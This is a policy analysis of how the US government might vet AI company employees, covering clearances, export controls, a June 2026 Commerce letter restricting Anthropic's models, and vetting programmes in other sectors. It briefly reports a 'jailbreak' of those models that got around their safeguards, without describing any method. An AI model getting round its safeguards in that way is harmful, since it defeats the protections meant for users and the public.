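The choice of criteria is still open, because SEAD 4 does not automatically cover commercial AI staff. It applies to people who need classified information and to holders of "sensitive positions", which are jobs within or in support of a federal agency that could materially affect national security. An engineer who maintains a commercial model is not working in support of an agency. If the government extended the category to such engineers, the bar on cannabis users would apply to them, because the directive applies the Bond Amendment to sensitive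 positions too. Separate criteria for AI staff could keep the questions about money, computer misuse and mishandled information, add one about work for rival companies, and apply the same standard to cannabis as to alcohol.

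## The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic and foreign researchers

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance, so many of the people who build frontier models are ineligible. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that the government can also use export law to shut foreign researchers out of commercial models. For two weeks or more, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's most capable models.

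### The letter and its withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June about two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. DW (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that it could stop employees in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models.

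Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Reuters (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not say what had prompted the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays press reports of a different account from the White House adviser David Sacks, who said the administration had told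 Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

In both accounts, officials were worried about what outsiders could make the models do. Neither side accused an Anthropic employee of wrongdoing. The company's foreign researchers lost access because export law restricts access by nationality and Lutnick had made no exception for staff.

A second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew all the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude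 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore needed a licence for 14 days to use Mythos 5 and 18 days to use Fable 5.

Administration officials had already floated a broader ban that would bar foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, according to a report by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite in their Just Security article on vetting foreign AI talent. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed in early June. The State of AI, also citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

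The withdrawal applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the department could send a similar letter about a future model from any company.

### What counts as an export

Export controls apply to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

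The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. It has often sent such "is-informed" letters to semiconductor firms about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Anthropic letter as unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world and models that had been under no export restriction.

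In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identified two other ways in which the letter was new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now.

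For an AI company's staff, the second change matters more than the first. Under the older view, a foreign engineer using a model received an export only if an answer contained controlled technology, but the letter required a licence for any use, even to tidy up a memo. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that a company using such a model could also make a deemed export if its internal tools automatically passed a foreign employee's requests to the model.

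An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, describes the action as a "significant new application" of export powers. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it kept the models from allies who needed them for cyber defence (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

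Lutnick may have had good grounds for acting quickly against a dangerous flaw, but the letter was a bad way to manage staff. It gave officials no information about any employee and did not distinguish custodians of the model weights from sales staff.

### How many researchers are foreign

Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also report that 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, citing MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. They date this sample to the 2024 NeurIPS conference and similar meetings, but the data are probably older, because MacroPolo's second tracker,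 published in 2024, used papers from NeurIPS 2022.

Neither figure measures the share of an AI company's staff who are foreign nationals. The 70 per cent includes naturalised Americans and US-born people who took a degree abroad. The 38 per cent is based on where people studied, which is a rough guide to their nationality at the time and a poor one ten years later. Conference authors also differ from company staff, since many work at universities and AI companies publish only part of their work. The companies do not release figures on their staff's nationality, and there is no published count of the people who can copy a frontier model's weights.

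These definitions could give very different counts. Suppose that 210 of the invented laboratory's 300 pretraining researchers (70 per cent) are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and that 60 of them are US citizens, 70 are permanent residents and 80 hold temporary visas. A rule requiring an ordinary clearance would shut out the 150 who are not citizens. A deemed-export rule would affect only the 80 visa holders, but a reader of a headline about "foreign talent" might assume all 210 were affected.

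### Non-citizens and the Limited Access Authorization

A non-citizen needed for classified work can receive at most a Limited Access Authorization. The manual for government contractors reserves it for rare cases in which the person has unusual skill or expertise that is urgently needed for a specific government contract and no cleared or clearable American is readily available.

The authorisation covers specified information up to Secret. It excludes intelligence material and anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. Under Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information, the government must also be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life. A researcher who left Beijing five years ago would probably not qualify, because American investigators cannot easily interview former neighbours and employers there.

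This arrangement suits a foreign engineer who is the only expert on one radar component, but it would work badly for an AI company with 150 non-citizens on one research team. If the government classified frontier weights as Top Secret, none of the 150 could handle them. If it chose Secret, a British researcher might qualify and a Chinese one almost certainly would not, and officials would have to grant large numbers of authorizations that the manual treats as rare. Some allied governments are more flexible about citizenship in their own vetting.

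Permanent residents (green-card holders) have the same status as other non-citizens for security clearances, but under export law they are not foreign persons. Neither are refugees and others with protected status, so a company can show any of these people controlled technology without a licence. It is less clear whether the Anthropic order covered green-card holders. Mayer Brown describes it as covering "any foreign person", which excludes them, while Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", which in ordinary speech includes them.

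### Naturalised and dual citizens

A naturalised American can hold any clearance, including Top Secret. Difficulties arise at adjudication, under Guidelines B (foreign influence) and C (foreign preference).

Under Guideline B, adjudicators consider whether ties abroad could expose a person to pressure or divide their loyalties. A foreign relative is a concern only if the contact creates a heightened risk of exploitation, inducement or coercion. The adjudicator considers which country the relative lives in, whether that country tries to obtain secrets from Americans, and what the relative does there. A brother in a Chinese ministry would matter a great deal, even if he and the applicant rarely spoke, while a sister who teaches in Toronto seldom would. Ties to the United States can mitigate the concern if the adjudicator finds them so deep and long-standing that the applicant would resolve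 any conflict in the country's favour. Foreign property and business interests raise similar questions.

Guideline C covers conduct that shows a preference for another country. Dual citizenship alone is not disqualifying, nor is using the rights that come with it, such as voting in a foreign election, but hiding a foreign passport from a security officer can disqualify someone.

These rules draw finer distinctions than the June letter because officials applying them examine the particular relative and country. Their results are also hard to predict. Two naturalised engineers with parents in the same Chinese city could receive different decisions, depending on the parents' jobs and how long each engineer had lived in the United States. The 98 per cent success rate that the industry committee heard covers all contractors' cases, so it does not show how applicants with close family abroad fare.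 The government should publish a separate rate for those applicants before extending these guidelines to AI staff.

### Technology control plans and screening by contacts

Khawam and Schnabel argue that AI companies should borrow the method other industries use to employ foreign staff under the deemed-export rule. A technology control plan is a company's written procedure for deciding who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements:

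- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- screening of personnel
- training
- self-evaluation

An AI company would have to adapt the information security element. An aerospace firm can record who opened a drawing, but an AI model can generate controlled information that was not in any existing file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would deter misuse, help reveal violations, and give the company evidence if it had to report a violation to the government.

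They take their approach to screening from the weapons export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. One provision lets an organisation share certain weapons data with employees of other nationalities if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, so nationality alone does not decide who gets access. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

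Khawam and Schnabel would match the depth of screening to the job. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for chemical, biological or cyber dangers, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would be judged under a version of the federal adjudicative guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. At the invented laboratory, the review of contacts would cover the 50 dangerous-capability evaluators.

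Three invented researchers show how much the method changes the result.

| Researcher | Ordinary clearance | Deemed-export rule | Screening by contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa, no ties to hostile states | Ineligible | Foreign person, may need a licence | Little concern |
| Chinese citizen with a green card, parents in Beijing | Ineligible | Not a foreign person | Review of contacts |
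| US-born citizen, paid adviser to a Chinese company | Eligible, though the contract would count against them | Not a foreign person | Serious concern |

Of the three, only the Canadian needs the government's permission under the deemed-export rule, despite posing the least risk. Screening people by their contacts at least focuses on those who pose the risk.

It also has weaknesses. If "continuing contact" with a country's nationals includes phone calls to a parent, almost every researcher who grew up in China will have substantive contacts, and a careless company could in effect end up with a nationality rule. The company also depends heavily on what employees disclose about themselves. California's background-check law can make discreet foreign-influence checks difficult, and the federal help with vetting that the White House offered in June may be the best way around that.

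Some people would still need licences. Existing exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that person cannot do the controlled work until officials decide. The United States has a policy of refusing licences to share weapons data with Chinese nationals. A company cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will count as weapons data, so Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but they would not exclude them from the models generally.

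### The case for tighter limits

People who want stricter rules on foreign staff argue first that foreign governments can coerce employees through relatives abroad. An intelligence officer might visit a researcher's parents and then call the researcher, who may be honest, solvent and devoted to their employer. Nothing in the researcher's past would predict how they respond, because they have done nothing wrong, and the pressure can begin years after the company has finished its checks. An American whose whole family lives in Ohio can still be bribed or deceived, but a foreign state has far less power to threaten that family.

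Another argument is that the rules should be consistent. The government does not normally let non-citizens read Confidential reports. If a frontier model could help an adversary's military more than such a report could, it seems strange to let that adversary's citizens maintain the model, especially since nobody can take the weights back once a state has copied them.

Foreign states recruit employees of technology companies. Beijing runs talent programmes such as Qiming, and the chief executive of Strider, a security intelligence firm, says that foreign states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries, Constantin reports. American prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with working for Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials had persuaded them in 2014 and 2015 to collect private data on dissidents and critics, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter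 Employees and Saudi National Charged*. A former Google engineer stole AI secrets to help China.

The argument became more urgent on 9 October 2026, when FBI agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television, about two days after someone put it there. Executives discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room.

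Prosecutors later told the court that the engineer had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He allegedly replied that he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

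Prosecutors have charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. They have not charged him with espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted for a foreign state, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). He has not been convicted.

If the allegations are true, the case supports the general warning about state recruitment but gives less support to the obvious remedies. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer held a green card and had lived in the United States for more than ten years. Under the usual definition in export law, he was not a foreign person, so the deemed-export rule would not have restricted him. A clearance requirement would have kept him from cleared work,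 but he already had no authority to attend meetings in that room. A rule about who may use models would not have kept him out of a corridor.

A review of his contacts might have done better, since he also worked part-time for a venture capital fund that aimed to expand the technology industry in the Middle East. But the review would have had to cover Saudi Arabia, because a company that looked only for links to China and Russia would have missed him. The researchers consulted for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information.

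The Twitter case is also weak support for a nationality rule, because one of the two employees was Saudi and the other was American.

### Where excluded researchers would go

The main argument against exclusion is that the United States leads in AI partly because it attracts people from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel report that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, though they do not say which researchers the figure covers. They warn that treating every foreign national as a risk by default would push talent towards competitors, above all China, which offers grants and positions to returning scientists and to foreigners.

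China's recruiting has not gone well so far. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A Canadian or Indian researcher turned away by an American company would be more likely to go to London or Toronto than to Beijing. This weakens the claim that excluding foreign researchers would send the world's talent to China.

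The claim is much stronger for Chinese researchers, who have family and job offers in China and speak the language. They would also take what they know, including training methods. A rule meant to keep American methods from China could therefore send some of those methods there if it led experienced researchers to return. Dismissing or sidelining people who already know the secrets would make this problem worse, while restricting which secrets new recruits can learn would avoid it.

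Nobody knows how many people would leave. The June episode lasted 18 days at most, which is too short for most people to change country. The administration has also made it harder to hire foreign researchers in other ways, so the effect of any one rule would be difficult to isolate. Supporters of exclusion also cannot say how many thefts it would prevent. There are few known cases, and some involved people whom export law would not have stopped.

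Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to keep strict limits for the few people who can copy weights or switch off safeguards, and to screen everyone else based on their contacts and access. Requiring citizenship for the hypothetical laboratory's 25 weight custodians would do the company little harm, but requiring it for all 300 pretraining researchers would remove half the team under the numbers assumed above.

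In April, OpenAI proposed the opposite approach when Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. Citizenship would make more researchers eligible for clearances and exempt them from the deemed-export rule. A foreign intelligence service could still reach their parents abroad, so an adjudicator would have to weigh the same risk of coercion under Guideline B.

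## The June 2026 White House memorandum and vetting without a classified contract

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June shut out Anthropic's foreign staff without any individual assessment. A week earlier, on 5 June 2026, President Trump had signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which offered AI companies help in identifying individuals who pose a risk. The memorandum is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but one clause concerns the companies' own security and mentions vetting their staff.

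### The offer and the October deadline

In section 4(c) of the White House memorandum, Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. They may include shared threat intelligence, practice attacks on AI systems, stronger data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

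The clause uses the word "may", so an agency could comply without vetting anyone. Trump did not specify which employees the government would check, what it would look for, what it would tell the company or how a rejected employee could object. The work depends on available funding, and the memorandum gives nobody a right enforceable in court. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that companies are free to decline.

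The clause gives no task to the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI, the two bodies with the most experience of vetting private employees who have no classified contract. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, the centre belongs to an NSA unit that already helps defence contractors with cybersecurity. DCSA is part of the Defense Department and could investigate on the department's behalf.

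The 120 days ended on 3 October, and by early December no agency appeared to have announced a vetting scheme. In October the NSA's centre, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined other agencies in publishing advice on handling AI incidents, according to NSA (2026). The White House's most visible agreement with AI companies, a commitment that six of them signed at the end of September, focuses instead on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials have since met the same companies and set a deadline for external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own vetting rules, but could not tell the company whether an employee works for a foreign intelligence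 service.

The government may have done more than it has announced. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. But a scheme covering hundreds of commercial employees would be hard to hide, since most of them would have to fill in forms and consent to the checks. A pilot for a few security staff could more easily have escaped notice.

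### What RAND proposed

The offer addresses a gap, because a company with no classified contract has no sponsor, and DCSA will not investigate its staff without one. Mitch and colleagues described three ways around this in 2025.

The most thorough option would extend clearances to researchers whose work is of national interest, even if they have no federal contract. DCSA would carry out the full investigation and then enrol the researchers in continuous vetting. Only US citizens would qualify.

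Alternatively, the government could run only parts of the investigation, such as the search for links to foreign intelligence services, and share what it found with the company. The company would then decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. Foreign nationals could take part, but DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures to offer this service.

The lightest option is a pass-fail check. A company would submit the names of people seeking sensitive roles, and a federal agency would compare them with security databases. The agency would report only a pass or fail for each category of concern, such as terrorism, serious crime or ties to foreign intelligence.

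Mitch and colleagues also suggested clearing a few employees so that they could receive classified warnings. An industry expert told them that the government shares too much technical data that companies can collect themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. An assessment of which states are targeting AI companies would be most useful to a chief executive and a head of security, so a handful of clearances might be enough. However, the company would learn almost nothing from those clearances about the engineers who can copy its weights.

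In the June memorandum, Trump also told the Office of Personnel Management to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. The reserve is another possible route to clearances, because its members' government work would give an agency a reason to sponsor them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by Institute for Law & AI researchers, had recommended a similar reserve because ordinary clearances take far too long for a crisis.

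If many reservists came from AI companies, the government would end up vetting some of those companies' staff. But it would choose reservists for their usefulness in an emergency, and some of them, such as specialists in biological weapons, may have no access to model weights. Crowell & Moring also ask whether joining the reserve could become an expectation for companies that want government work.

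### What Congress passed in 2025

Congress had considered similar measures before the memorandum. ClearanceJobs reported that the Intelligence Authorization Act would require an "AI Security Playbook". One paragraph listed clearance adjudications alongside the protection of model weights, insider threat measures, network controls and counterintelligence. The provision probably came from the House version of the act, H.R. 5167, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Congress Docket's *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies* describes a stand-alone bill, H.R. 3919, that also called for the NSA to write such a playbook.

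ClearanceJobs read too much into the list in treating it as a sign that AI security and clearance policy were converging. A playbook would have told officials how to protect advanced AI, but it would not have let them sponsor anyone for a clearance. ClearanceJobs's own example was a hypothetical programme in which the government builds AI inside its own secure environment, where staff would need clearances anyway.

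Congress then passed the intelligence act as one division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. The playbook seems to have become section 6601, which requires the NSA to publish security guidance against theft and sabotage by foreign states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the section without mentioning clearances. Under this law, the NSA can advise a company to vet its staff, but an agency that wants to investigate them needs authority from another source.

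### Three programmes that already vet private staff

The government already vets many private-sector employees who have no classified contract. Three of its vetting programmes could serve as templates for AI companies.

| | Private-sector clearance | Transport worker credential | Pathogen risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13549 (2010) | Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 | USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Bioterrorism Act of 2002 |
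| Checks | Full clearance investigation | Identity, immigration status, criminal record, terrorism links | Database search for legally barred categories of person |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security | Transportation Security Administration | Health or agriculture department, on the FBI's findings |
| Non-citizens | Ineligible | Permanent residents and some visa holders | Eligible, with exceptions |
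| Challenge | Written reasons, reply and appeal | Appeal or waiver, then a judge | Departmental review, then court |

The private-sector clearance is for people who help protect critical infrastructure. It requires a nomination from a federal official and normally goes no higher than Secret unless the person has shown a need for more. Homeland Security could probably include AI developers, because it already treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. The programme would suit people who need warnings, but it could not cover a whole team of people who safeguard model weights, because holders must still need classified information.

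The transport worker credential covers a far larger group of more than two million people, including dockers, lorry drivers and merchant sailors who need to enter secure parts of ports without an escort. Espionage and terrorism convictions disqualify an applicant permanently, while offences such as robbery or fraud do so for a number of years. Each port's operator still decides whether a cardholder has business there, so the card alone does not entitle anyone to enter. The credential is also open to people on several skilled-worker visas, including the H-1B and O-1 visas that many foreign AI researchers hold.

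The Transportation Security Administration gives rejected applicants its reasons, but it can withhold classified information. Applicants can argue that the record is wrong, or accept it and ask for a waiver. If the case reaches an administrative law judge, the judge can read the classified evidence without showing it to the applicant. The applicant still cannot answer that evidence, but at least someone outside the agency examines it.

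The port check looks for known criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to apply to an AI company. Chemical plants also had to screen staff against the terrorist watch list until Congress let that programme lapse in 2023, and Mitch and colleagues report that the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A foreign intelligence service would try to send someone who has no criminal record and isn't on the watch list.

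The pathogen programme is a closer match. Anyone who works with pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus needs government approval, which lasts up to three years. The laboratory registers with the government, and the person sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI then checks its databases to see whether the law bars the person from this work. Those barred include fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, certain nationals of states that sponsor terrorism, and anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. In 2008 a commission on weapons of mass destruction, set up by Congress, counted nearly 15,000 people with approval.

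Laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents must also assess their own staff before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. An AI company and the government could divide vetting in the same way. The government would search records only it can see, and the company would watch for changes in behaviour that no database would show.

The company's part matters because records can miss a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access to dangerous pathogens until 2007, several years after the FBI began its checks, and died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, he passed its checks, which looked for convictions and other formal bars, after committing the murders.

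### Why companies cannot do it alone

An AI company can interview candidates, call their references and monitor its own computers, but in California it must tell people about much of this. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of living. The employer must give the person a separate written notice that names the firm and explains the purpose, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. The firm generally cannot report convictions more than seven years old. Anyone whose rights the employer violates can sue for their losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

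The copy of the report is a greater problem than notice or permission, because a foreign agent could learn from it which contacts the investigator had found and which the investigator had missed. Notice and permission are not serious obstacles, since applicants for federal clearances also know that the government is investigating them. The act allows a company to investigate suspected misconduct without notice, but a routine check on 670 people would not qualify.

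Other laws limit what a company can do with the answers. California's constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government, so a company must be able to justify intrusive questions. Mitch and colleagues note that California forbids employers to ask about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law bars discrimination by national origin and, in most cases, discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, permanent residents and refugees. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department findings that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. An AI company that questioned only its Chinese-born engineers about their relatives would take a similar risk.

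A federal requirement would remove some of these obstacles. ICRAA allows reports of older convictions if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look for them. The federal ban on national-origin discrimination has an exception for jobs with national security requirements under a statute or executive order, and the citizenship rule has an exception for employers that must comply with a law, regulation or executive order. The voluntary partnerships in the June memorandum probably would not qualify, because they do not require companies to do anything. A company that joined one could receive the government's help and still be liable for how it used the results.

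Changing employment law would not give a company access to intelligence files. An agency may know that a candidate met a foreign intelligence officer at a conference, but it may have learned this from an informant or an intercepted call. The Privacy Act of 1974 also generally stops agencies from disclosing their records on citizens and permanent residents without written consent. Employees could consent, but few would feel free to refuse if their jobs depended on it.

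### Reasons and appeals

The choice between a pass-fail answer, shared information and a new statute depends partly on how much a rejected employee should be told. A pass-fail answer protects intelligence sources and keeps personal details from the employer, but it leaves the employee, and usually the company, unable to tell a serious suspicion from a clerical error. If the check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the invented laboratory's broad list, about seven honest people would lose access to sensitive work without knowing why.

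American courts have dealt with similar cases. During the Korean War the Coast Guard barred merchant seamen from ships as security risks without telling them the specific accusations or who made them. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955) the federal appeals court that covers California held that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away something important. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer after the Navy withdrew his clearance. Officials had relied on statements from people he could not question, and the Court found that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised that procedure.

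The government could reply that it would not be dismissing anyone, because the company asked for the check and makes the final decision. This argument is reasonable if the company can overrule the result, but much weaker if a company that ignored a failed check would lose its government partnership or be blamed for any later theft. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, but that case concerned access to the government's secrets. A commercial model's weights belong to the company, so the government has less claim to decide in secret who may work on them.

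Sharing the findings would be fairer if the employee received the same report and could correct it. But the employer might then learn about debts, affairs or illnesses that had nothing to do with spying. Agencies would also leave out their most sensitive evidence unless someone at the company had a clearance to read it, so the company might receive full details of minor problems and only a hint of the serious ones.

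Congress could combine the better parts of both approaches. The company would learn only whether the employee had passed, while the employee would receive reasons and a hearing before a judge who could read any classified evidence. A cleared lawyer could challenge that evidence on the employee's behalf. The transport worker programme already has such a judge, so the lawyer would be the only addition.

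### Mission creep and political use

A vetting scheme can expand after people have accepted it. Port checks followed the attacks of September 2001, but they also exclude people with recent convictions for fraud or drug dealing. An agency running a pass-fail service could add new grounds for exclusion without announcing them, because companies would still see only the result. Under a statute like the pathogen law, which lists most of the barred groups, officials would have to ask Congress to add to the list.

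In June, the administration set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. By December, according to VandeHei, the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and its oversight resembled "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei does not name the models or the sources, so the account needs confirming. If it is accurate, companies have reason to doubt that voluntary vetting would stay voluntary.

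The government could also use vetting against critics. The Coast Guard asked seamen about their political beliefs and associations until the Supreme Court ruled in *Schneider v. Smith* (1968) that Congress had not authorised such questions. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected his claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the damage to its business was small. An AI company could have to stop work if all its weight custodians needed government approval and lost it.

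The June memorandum increases this concern by directing agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the government from using an AI system the government depends on. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, and the listed examples include continued sharing of threat intelligence but not vetting. The termination rule might not apply to a partnership, which is not necessarily a contract. But an agency that had ended a company's contracts over a policy dispute would have little reason to keep vetting its staff.

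Civil-liberties groups have so far concentrated on other parts of the memorandum. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in how agencies deploy AI (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The objections to vetting may be stronger, because an AI company's staff include people who criticise government uses of AI and sometimes refuse to work on them. Sharing information with the company offers some protection, since it could disregard a report that listed only an employee's opinions. A statute could protect employees further by forbidding officials to consider lawful political activity and letting employees challenge a decision outside the agency that made it.

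### Capacity

The number of people involved would be manageable. If five companies the size of the invented laboratory each submitted a broad list of 670 people, the total would be 3,350. Fully investigating all of them would add about 2.4 per cent to DCSA's yearly high-risk cases. Database searches would take much less work, and the transport programme already uses them for its two million cardholders.

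Interpreting what the search finds is the difficult part. An analyst has to know something about both espionage and AI research to decide whether a researcher's email to a Chinese professor is ordinary collaboration or a sign of recruitment. Institute for Law & AI researchers found that the government's AI teams are generally small and overextended, and that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models. Those skills would help its analysts judge what a researcher could steal, but the NSA has less experience judging private employees. Many of those employees might distrust an intelligence agency that vetted them and also examined their employer's models.

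Homeland Security has more experience, but its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost about a third of its staff, according to Horizon. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that nearly all the agency's senior career officials have been forced out. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no role for the agency in the administration's latest AI security project. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House task force and also sets the government's clearance policy. He is therefore well placed to start a vetting scheme, but he would be setting the rules for judging employees of companies that his task force oversees.

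The pathogen programme is the best model for a permanent scheme. It has a short statutory list of grounds for refusal, an FBI search and a separate department that makes the decision. Congress should add written reasons, an independent appeal and a ban on political criteria, and drop the bar on drug users. Until Congress acts, agencies could use the June memorandum to run a small pilot, limited to consenting staff with custody of model weights, and let the company overrule the result. The pilot would show how often the government's files contain anything useful about these staff, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies now knows.

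## Access rules at nuclear power plants and weapons sites

The government checks people who handle dangerous pathogens mainly by searching its own files, while American nuclear power plants rely more on the employer. The company that runs a plant must check its staff against federal standards, watch them at work and decide who may enter. The Energy Department goes further with people who handle nuclear weapons, reassessing each of them every year. Both systems address the damage a person could do, and a reactor worker can spend a whole career at a plant without holding a clearance.

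### Getting into a reactor site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, sent the plants a series of security orders after the attacks of September 2001, including one on staff access in January 2003. It later replaced the orders with permanent rules (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2009). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone allowed to enter without an escort a plant's protected area or the vital areas inside it, which house safety equipment. It also covers armed guards, the officials who run the vetting, and anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely.

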